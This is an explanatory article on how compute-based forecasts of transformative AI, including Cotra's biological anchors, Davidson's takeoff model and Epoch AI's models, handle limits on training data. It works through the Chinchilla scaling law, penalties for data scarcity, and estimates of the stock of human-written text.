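# Data limits in compute-based AI forecasts: extra compute cost or separate constraint?

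## What is a compute-based AI forecast, and how can it account for data?

A compute-based AI forecast predicts when an AI capability will arrive by estimating when someone will be able to pay for the computation needed to train a model that has it. Forecasters mostly apply the method to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. During training, a model adjusts itself to a large body of examples, called training data, and using more computation has so far produced more capable models fairly reliably. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mainly from text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. Forecasters have either assumed that there is enough data, counted a shortage as extra computation, or treated data as a separate limit.

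### From compute to a date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). In 2022, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a guide to Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. According to the guide, a practical reason to base forecasts on compute is that it is fairly easy to measure, while "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit.

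Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year, which is 2020 in Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. If one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, as in Davidson's illustration, a 2025 run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A single multiplier is a simplification, because the gains depend on the size of the run, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). It found that a decade of progress that an earlier estimate put at 22,000-fold could be as little as 20-fold for a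 run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from 2023, is a convenient example of how such a forecast reaches a date.

1. Estimate the compute required, T, in effective FLOP. Epoch derived T by asking how closely a model must imitate expert scientific writing before a human judge needs thousands of words to tell the two apart. Cotra had instead worked from the computation done by the human brain and by evolution.
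2. Project the compute that developers can afford. This is the product of dollars spent on the largest training run (I), FLOP per dollar (F) and algorithmic efficiency (A). Epoch started from an estimated $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which comes to some 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and let all three factors grow.
3. Read off the first year in which A × I × F exceeds T.

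Nobody knows T or the growth rates well, so Epoch ran the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges. The median arrival year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. The inequality in step 3 has no term for data, but data enters step 1 through the formula Epoch used to connect compute with performance.

### The Chinchilla law

That formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For each model they recorded the loss, the error it makes in predicting text, and they fitted a scaling law to the results:

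L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β the error due to its limited training. The exponents α and β set how fast these two errors shrink. (The A in this formula is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the algorithmic efficiency in the forecast.)

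The published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from a figure and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting routine had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained its own flagship model on 20. The refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

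With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size error, and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the training error.

Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Processing the token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, and gives the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens therefore roughly doubles the compute.

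If a developer with ten times the compute uses all of it to train a larger model, the size error falls but the training error stays the same and soon makes up most of what is left. Using it all on more tokens leaves the size error unchanged in the same way. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Because α and β are nearly equal, this means raising parameters and tokens at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. The ratio settles at around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with Chinchilla, the model the law is named after. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That was about as much compute as they had used for Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the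 tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Compute-based forecasts need to account for how fast the need for text grows with compute. Under the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, a hundredfold rise in compute required only about 3.5 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, it requires ten times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues project a need for 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 216 trillion at 1.3 × 10²⁸. A forecast that some capability needs 10²⁸ FLOP of ordinary pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data) therefore implies that it also needs close to 200 trillion tokens.

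Later work supports the growth rate better than the formula. A refit of the Chinchilla data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the optimal token count grows as compute to the power 0.49, and a separate fit on filtered educational web text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gives 0.46. The first paper also found that the two-variable formula describes the data less well than more flexible statistical fits, though the optimal allocations are much the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training loss, and only for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run go far above that ratio, so they need more text than the law implies.

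Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they called the "infinite data regime". Every run used less text than the corpus contained, so no model saw the same token twice, and D could stand for both the number of tokens processed and the number of distinct tokens. These numbers differ once text runs short and tokens are repeated. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses U for the number of distinct tokens and D for U times the number of training passes, or complete runs through the dataset. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one, so the 6ND rule still gives the compute used, but it no longer gives the benefit to the model.

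### Plentiful data, a compute penalty or a separate limit

The simplest treatment is to assume that data is plentiful, which leaves step 3 unchanged. Davidson lists this among the limitations of his framework, which models software and compute but "not data/environments". Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* supports the assumption by arguing that compute should usually be the tighter bottleneck, since tokens need to grow only about half as fast as compute (on a logarithmic scale). With training compute growing about fourfold a year, the need for tokens would double yearly. But this compares only growth in demand. Chip factories can expand in a way that the stock of human writing cannot, so demand also has to be compared with supply for both chips and text.

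Another treatment counts a data shortage as extra compute instead of including data as a separate input. A developer without enough new text can repeat the old text, train a larger model on it, or have a model write more, which the Epoch framework describes as "borrowing compute". All of these use extra FLOP, so the forecaster multiplies the compute requirement T by a penalty m, and the capability arrives when A × I × F exceeds m × T.

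A forecaster can also give data its own supply and its own limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* treats data scarcity as one of four possible constraints, along with electric power, chip manufacturing and the delays inside very large computing clusters. Each constraint caps the size of the largest training run, and the lowest cap sets the overall limit. Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Chips alone would have allowed 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, according to a summary in The Decoder, an AI news site, and data was the most uncertain of the four constraints.

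### The compute penalty m(L, U)

The penalty has an exact definition. For a target loss L and a stock of U distinct tokens,

m(L, U) = (compute needed to reach L with U distinct tokens) ÷ (compute needed to reach L with unlimited tokens)

When U is at least as large as the optimal token count for that loss, m equals 1 and the assumption of plentiful data is harmless. As U falls below that count, m rises, and a forecaster needs to estimate how steeply.

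The Chinchilla law gives a first estimate of the compute penalty for missing data. The table uses the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues and assumes that each token is used in training only once, so a developer short of text can compensate only by training a larger model. Under these assumptions, the penalty depends only on the share of the optimal token count that is available, whatever the target loss.

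| Distinct tokens available, as a share of the optimum | Model size, relative to the optimum | Compute penalty m |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 17 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 62 | 12 |
| 15% | about 6,300 | about 950 |
| 14% or less | no size is enough | infinite |

Halving the text raises the compute needed to reach the target by only about a quarter, because the model must be two and a half times as large but processes half as many tokens. With a fifth of the text, training takes 12 times as much compute. With a little less text than that, the training error alone exceeds the total error that the target allows, so no amount of compute is enough.

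These numbers are only illustrative, and they err in both directions. Forbidding repetition makes the penalty too high wherever a model learns something from a second reading, and experiments on repeated text have measured how much it learns. The law also makes the penalty too low, because it adds up the two errors as if missing text harmed small and large models equally. Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens and found that the harm grows with model size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a law in which every finite dataset has a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss gets worse even with unlimited compute. A larger model therefore makes up for missing data less well than the table implies.

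In both papers, as in the table, a fixed stock of text sets a floor on the loss. For an infinitely large model with no compute limit, the curve Xu and colleagues fitted gives a floor of about 3.3 at 100 million distinct tokens and about 2.8 at 400 million. A developer with 400 million tokens and a target loss of 2.5 therefore faces an infinite penalty, at least with those training methods. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so these values are weak evidence of where the floor lies for trillions of tokens.

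Even a finite penalty can require more compute than developers can afford. Epoch's interactive model caps spending on one training run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. While compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a penalty of 4 delays a forecast by one year and a penalty of 1,000 delays it by five. If spending reaches the cap before then, the delay depends on cheaper chips and better algorithms and may be much longer.

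A compute penalty is the right treatment where m is finite and the extra compute is affordable, and a separate limit is right where m is infinite or the extra compute is too expensive. Measuring m can settle much of the disagreement between the two. U can also change during the wait, since people keep writing and companies can buy text that is not on the open web. Bryant and Liu put a price on new data and work out how to split a budget between buying more and repeating existing data. When data is free, their result matches Chinchilla's, and as data becomes more expensive, the best split shifts towards smaller datasets and more training passes.

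Measurement cannot settle which loss to measure. L is the error on a particular kind of data, usually web text, and a transformative system may need skills that web text hardly covers. Epoch AI doubted that data in general would hold back progress, but thought a shortage of high-quality data for some essential tasks was more likely. It gave the example of robotics, where skills learned in simulation may transfer badly to the real world. The penalty could then be close to 1 for predicting text and infinite for handling objects, and a forecast of AI that does both would have to use the larger figure.

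## How have the main forecasting models counted data?

Most later forecasts build on Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which accounts for how much data a transformative model would need but not for whether anyone could supply it. Cotra estimated how much experience the model would have to learn from, used that amount to calculate its training compute, and then projected when a developer could pay for the compute.

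Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, and she warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her median date of about 2050 no longer seems plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but later forecasters have kept using her method for estimating the compute requirement.

The report gives six estimates of that requirement, called anchors. Two of them estimate the total directly. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years and arrives at a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The other four calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of data it must learn from. Three of these are "neural network" anchors, and the fourth takes the model's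 size from the human genome.

### Cotra's training formula

The formula for these four anchors is

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- **F** is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, meaning the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words of reading. A model that reads 3,000 words in a real second gets through about a thousand subjective seconds, so F does not depend on how fast the hardware runs. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶. She started from an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain and raised it tenfold, mainly because things that people design tend to be less efficient than things that evolved.
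- **P** is the number of parameters. In the neural network anchors she derived it from F, using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and got a central value of about 3 × 10¹⁴. That is slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.
- **K·P^α** is the number of separate pieces of feedback that training must provide. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the number by about 74%.
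- **H** is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

H × K·P^α is an amount of data, measured in subjective seconds of experience. Multiplying it by F converts it to FLOP, and the rest of the forecast uses only the FLOP. The formula also counts every piece of feedback as new, so it cannot represent a model going through the same material twice.

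Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, because a person needs hours to get good at a new game. The model has 3 billion parameters, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, and its F is 10¹¹.

1. The number of pieces of feedback is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion.
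2. At an hour each, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds of play, or seven million years.
3. At 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

(Cotra's text gives the parameter count as 10¹¹, but only 3 billion parameters give her result.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar the run would cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it. The same calculation calls for 65 billion hour-long sessions of learning a new game. To teach the model how to learn, and not just how to play a few particular games, the games must differ substantially from each other, and no one has anything like that many. Cotra says in passing that the argument assumes training data is not a bottleneck. The following year she proposed a similar test with a puzzle game. She told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for his podcast, that the hardest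 part would be finding a game with enough levels to train on.

### Why horizon length matters so much

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. H depends on what counts as one data point. For a language model, it may be a single word, because the model finds out at once whether it predicted the word correctly. For a model playing the strategy game StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute match that ends in a win or a loss. In the most extreme case, it is an animal's whole life, at the end of which the animal has either reproduced or not.

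A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If a trainer tells an image classifier only half the time whether it was right, the classifier needs more images but can process them all at once. If a task has five steps and the result appears only after the fifth, the model has to go through the steps in order every time. A trainer can shorten the wait only by rewarding partial progress.

Cotra divided the range into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale and made each band an anchor. The last two columns are based on her medians. The first of these is training FLOP divided by an F of 10¹⁶, and the second is that result divided by a billion seconds (about 32 years).

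| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Weight | Median training FLOP | Subjective seconds of data | 32-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% | 10³¹ | 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 15% | 10³⁸ | 10²² | 10 trillion |

The model is the same size in every row. The median compute rises by a factor of ten million from the short band to the long band, and the longer horizon alone accounts for a factor of a million. Almost all of the extra compute therefore goes to processing more experience. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so the long-horizon anchor requires roughly a hundred times the experience that all of them would have had if each had lived to 32.

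Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly present methods learn. Professional players master a game like StarCraft in a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar played it for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra argues that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training algorithms are far less efficient and have not improved dramatically in decades, so developers would probably have to train the model to be a good learner. Evolution gave animals that ability by testing them over whole generations, and it might take a comparable time, months or years, to tell which of two similar models learns better.

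She also gives reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. Some skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts around twenty, but it beat strong players because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Trainers can also give early feedback by rating a model's individual steps on how well they expect them to work out, much as adults praise a child for doing homework that will benefit the child years later.

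Early feedback of this kind uses compute to stretch a scarce human input. A modest number of human ratings can train a small model to predict what people would approve of, and that model can score a much larger model's attempts as often as the developer likes. Cotra says the saving is large only if learning to judge an action takes many fewer parameters than learning to perform it. If judging is as hard as performing, shortening the horizon requires more human ratings or demonstrations, and her formula has no term for the supply of those either.

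Real training would mix horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mixture. If even 1% of the data must be year-long episodes, those episodes account for nearly all of the compute. Cotra also tried a rule that gives a fixed share of the data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 subjective years with a share of 20%. No experiment had measured the effective horizon, and she told Filan that scaling studies of it would be the most valuable research for improving such forecasts.

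### From FLOP to tokens

The short-horizon anchor requires the least compute of the three and is the closest to how developers train language models, so it is the easiest to compare with the supply of text. Training takes 10³¹ FLOP, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so the model must take in 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of data. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 100 billion subjective seconds, or three tokens a second, which means the anchor requires about 3,000 trillion tokens. That is about ten times the usable stock of public human text, since estimates of the stock centre on a few hundred trillion tokens.

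This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it could easily be too low. Multiplying Cotra's central values gives 2 × 10³² FLOP. Her 10³¹ is lower because it is the median she got by combining whole probability distributions. Epoch AI's guide to her report puts the short-horizon median at about 10³². At 2 × 10³² FLOP the model would need some 60,000 trillion tokens, about 200 times the stock. But not all of the data has to be text. Images, video and recordings of people at work also provide subjective seconds of experience, though nobody has shown how much they could substitute for reading.

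The Chinchilla law supports the lower figure. Its optimal run at 10³¹ FLOP has about 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The parameter count matches Cotra's central value, and the token count is only twice hers. The agreement is partly luck, because she made her estimate two years before Hoffmann and colleagues published the law and based the size of her model on the brain. Still, by both calculations, ordinary pretraining at this scale would need several times the stock of text.

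Human text cannot supply enough data for the medium and long horizons. At three tokens a second, the medium anchor needs about 10¹⁹ tokens, tens of thousands of times the stock. Cotra expected that experience on this scale would have to come from simulation. She imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The copies would run much faster than real time, and interaction with people could make up only a tiny part of the data.

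In such a run, the supply problem is how to build suitable worlds. Running them also takes compute. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that Cotra thought this would probably be less than the compute needed to run the model, though she was not confident. The same critique argues that the neural network and lifetime anchors can reasonably assume training environments like today's, but that this assumption is much harder to defend for the evolution anchor.

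### How Cotra handled the supply of data

Cotra turned her compute requirements into dates by projecting the price of computation, developers' willingness to spend, and the efficiency of algorithms. She did not project how many tokens, tasks or environments would exist in a given year. In her interview with Filan, she said transformative AI might arrive later than her model predicted if developers had the money for the compute and knew how to train the model but lacked other ingredients, such as data and environments. She also said it might arrive earlier, because several specialised models together might transform the economy before any single model could. She thought factors outside the model added considerable uncertainty, but less than the 22 orders of magnitude that her compute estimates already spanned.

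The report reserves 10% of the probability for the case that none of the anchors is enough. Cotra defines this as the chance that the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor, "even given access to the requisite data and environments", so the 10% covers only cases where the data is available and the compute still falls short. In her timeline this share shrinks to 3% by 2100, to allow for breakthroughs in algorithms. Her numbers include no separate discount for missing data.

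Data could also enter through the third projection, algorithmic efficiency. For this projection, Cotra relied heavily on an OpenAI study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, had fallen 44-fold. Because the researchers all trained on the same pictures, the study did not measure how quickly the need for new data falls.

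According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. With a doubling every two and a half years, the compute requirement falls 256-fold between 2020 and 2040, and the short-horizon median drops from 10³¹ to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecast does not specify which term of the formula shrinks. If processing each token takes less compute, F is lower and the model still needs 3,000 trillion tokens. If the model learns more from each token, K·P^α is lower and it needs about 12 trillion. The stock of human text is about a tenth of the first amount and many times the second, which is a few per cent of it, yet the forecast gives the same date for both.

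### The exchange of 2021–22

A commenter writing as greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language systems, criticized this gap in an online discussion of the report. Cotra had conceded that a maximally precise forecast would lower the probability somewhat, in case datasets and environments were not ready when the compute was. He thought this small adjustment understated what might be the larger bottleneck. In his view, GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already produced an enormous amount of training data for next-word prediction, which gave the developers something obvious to do with more compute. If next-word prediction stopped short of general intelligence, he argued, developers would need other data, and nobody knew what it would look like. The only upper bound he could offer on that data was the complete history of the Earth since life began.

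Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect data. This would only have to work for one transformative or dangerous task. He added that humans become generally intelligent on very little data, which proves that it is possible. He also thought Cotra had already allowed for the problem, since he read about half of her 10% as covering data and environments, and that anyone who wanted a larger allowance could change the figure to 25% in her spreadsheet.

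Reading the 10% as an allowance for a data shortage does not fit Cotra's text, which takes access to data for granted. Her spreadsheet would also handle such a shortage poorly. She assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, though she gradually reduces the probability of that case from 10% to 3%. A shortage of training tasks that people could fix in ten years would therefore count as a nearly permanent obstacle.

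The hiring argument depends on what the professionals produce. If all 2,000 typed one word a second for 2,000 hours a year, in five years they would write about 72 billion words, or roughly 100 billion tokens. That is a third of what GPT-3 trained on and 1/30,000 of what the short-horizon anchor requires. Spending a billion dollars this way would therefore add almost nothing to the supply of ordinary text. It could help a great deal if a small amount of carefully made data were enough to teach the skills that ordinary text does not, or if each professional built environments in which a model could practise millions of times.

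greghb doubted that money would be enough even there. People think of data as easy to buy, he argued, because the datasets they know are the ones that were easy to make, such as parallel translations and labelled videos. The tasks that would transform the economy are hard, and data that contains the structure needed to learn them may be just as hard to produce. Physics textbooks, for instance, print the answers to exercises at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict those pages a little better. Whether the existing text held enough of this signal to teach physics, he said, was something researchers did not even know how to test. He also rejected the comparison with humans. An infant's brain comes with the results of a long evolutionary process, and Cotra's model assumes a network that starts with none of them.

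Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with greghb on most specific points. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had presented Cotra's work to a general audience as the most informative forecast he knew of. In the exchange, he called missing data one of the most compelling objections to it and said the report would be much stronger if it covered the subject more fully. He doubted that developers needed to master only one of many possible transformative tasks, because if several independent tasks were each enough, transformative events should have been more common in history. He also expected that a network would need extensive training before it could learn as efficiently as a person, though he noted that some AI scientists disagree.

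He kept Cotra's estimates anyway. He reasoned that compute was still an important bottleneck, and that if data became the bottleneck instead, the growing investment in AI would shift to data. The internet holds a vast amount of information and is still growing. Companies can design products that collect data, and they can record their own staff at work. He thought science and engineering might be enough to transform the economy, and much of the work in those fields already leaves a digital record. If all this failed, developers might have AIs compete with each other, since much of the challenge in the human environment comes from other humans.

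Karnofsky's points make a permanent data shortage less likely, but they don't establish how long supply would take to catch up. Even if he is right about the incentives, a forecast that assumes the data will be ready when the compute is affordable can be years too early. His last suggestion, competition among AIs, is the kind of training Cotra had already sketched for her long-horizon anchor, with a median of 10³⁸ FLOP. Karnofsky himself expected it to be compute-intensive. If a shortage of human data pushes developers from next-word prediction to long simulated competition, the compute penalty could be as large as the gap between her short and long anchors, a factor of ten million. Shorter episodes would need less compute. Either way, a forecaster who expects AI competition to make up for the shortage should give more weight to the longer horizons and less to the short one.

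### Davidson, the Direct Approach and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extends Cotra's forecast by letting AI speed up AI research. Davidson took the compute requirement for full automation from Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a document by the AI Futures Project. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all of them than 20% of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, so AI takes over the remaining tasks sooner.

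Davidson's model leaves data out of this loop, which he lists as a limitation, and the omission affects the speed of the takeoff as well as its date. Suppose full automation took 100 times as much compute as 20% automation, and the available text were just enough to train a model at 20%. By the Chinchilla law, a model at 100% would need ten times as much text as exists. If each token could be used only once, no amount of compute could close that gap. Repeating text and using better data would reduce the problem, but any penalty that rises with compute would lengthen the later part of the takeoff most. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could ease the data limit by building datasets and environments.

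*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* raises the further objection that developers may be unable to get the data they need, however much text people have written. Copyright suits may restrict large datasets, websites may block web crawlers, and unions or healthcare groups may limit the recording of work in their industries. AI-generated text may also degrade what is left on the open web. According to the review, these obstacles may set timelines back by years, leave many sectors practically immune to automation, or both. Most of them are legal or political, and developers cannot overcome them by buying more chips, so a compute penalty would misrepresent them.

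Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecast has no separate term for data. Its compute requirement already includes the need for data, because the underlying scaling law assumes enough tokens for the best balance between model size and training data. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, for example, implies a dataset of about 1,800 trillion tokens. The kind of text also matters, since the target is a model that can imitate expert scientific writing, and there is far less of that than of ordinary web text. Epoch's later study of how far training runs could grow by 2030 sets a separate limit for data, but the earlier forecast does not use it.

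GATE, a more recent Epoch AI model, also includes the effect of automated AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it sets the training requirement the same way Cotra does. The requirement therefore includes the compute needed to process the data but assumes that the data exists.

| Model | Source of the compute requirement | Where the need for data enters | What the requirement assumes about supply |
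|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Biological anchors | Explicitly, as H × K·P^α, in the neural network and genome anchors | Data and environments are available; she suggests lowering the probability in case they are not, but gives no number |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's method | Inside the compute requirement | Data and environments are available; he lists the omission as a limitation |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI, 2023 | Scaling law and a target for imitating scientific text | Inside the compute requirement, through the optimal token count | Enough tokens for optimal training |
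| GATE, Epoch AI | Cotra's method | Inside the compute requirement | Data and environments are available |

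## How much human-made training data is there, and when would it run out?

Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the public web contains roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, if models can train on the good part of it several times. If training runs keep growing as they have, the researchers expect a single run to need all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Cotra, Davidson and the later forecasters projected when enough compute would be available, but not when text would run out.

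### The first warnings

A few months after Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla law, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022) that language models were limited by data rather than model size. Developers had been building models that were too large for the text they trained them on. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, the essay relied on Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. With those constants, Gopher's error from limited size is about 0.05 and its error from limited data is about 0.25. Doubling the tokens would have taken as much compute as doubling the parameters, but would have lowered the loss about four times as much.

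With the corrected constants, Gopher's training error is about 0.13, which cuts the advantage of more text to a little under threefold. The argument still holds for Gopher, but not for a model with 20 tokens per parameter, where the two errors are about equal. To keep them equal, a developer has to find ten times as much text for every hundredfold rise in compute, and nostalgebraist expected good text to become scarce soon.

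Later that year, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of ML data?* when training data would run out. They defined high-quality text as the kind developers then preferred, a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. They estimated that about 10 trillion tokens of it existed and that developers would use it up in 2024, with a 90% interval from early 2023 to late 2025. Lower-quality text would last until about 2032 or 2040, depending on how they projected demand. Even so, they gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That figure is the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch staff, and does not come from the model of supply and demand.

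The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, first published in 2022) moved the median date to 2028, mainly because of two findings by other researchers. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock of high-quality text by about five. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had shown that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together, these findings raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The increase came from developers learning to use more of the existing text, not from growth of the web, so a stock estimate of this kind is only valid for the training methods of its time.

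### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues built the new estimate in four steps.

1. **Count the pages.** They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web. They picked 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large collection of web text, asked Google how many results it had for each, and worked out how many pages the index must contain. Their median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
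2. **Convert pages to tokens.** An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. The central values multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. Sampling from the whole range of each input gave a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. **Remove the poor text.** Experiments on filtering suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.
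4. **Allow for repetition.** Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repeated training can make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of training passes.

Steps 3 and 4 roughly cancel out. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch AI's 2024 summary of the paper.

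Step 4 matters for compute-based forecasts because the 300 trillion tokens already include repeated training on the same text. The distinct, usable text is only 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or about 50 to 200 trillion. A forecaster who takes 300 trillion as the supply and then adds an allowance for repeated training counts the repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues checked the size of the web in two other ways. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, holds about 130 trillion tokens, a sensible lower figure for raw text. For an upper figure, they estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled this by the number of users in every other year to get a total of 3,100 trillion. Much of that text is on platforms that search engines cannot read.

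The growth rate of the stock is harder to estimate. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits what it stores. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. Even 10% is small compared with the growth in demand.

### How much text a training run needs

The rule C = 6ND and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter are enough to work out the demand for text. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

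D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion. The stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP because they expect the stock to be nearer 400 trillion tokens by the time developers have used all of it.

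To turn this into a date, they projected dataset sizes in two ways. The first extends the growth rate across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which was about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that rate leads to about 330 trillion in 2028. The second projects the compute in the largest training run and converts it to dataset size with the square-root formula. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the compute-based one slows down because money, chips and electricity limit compute growth. With the two weighted equally, the median year in which the largest dataset matches the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

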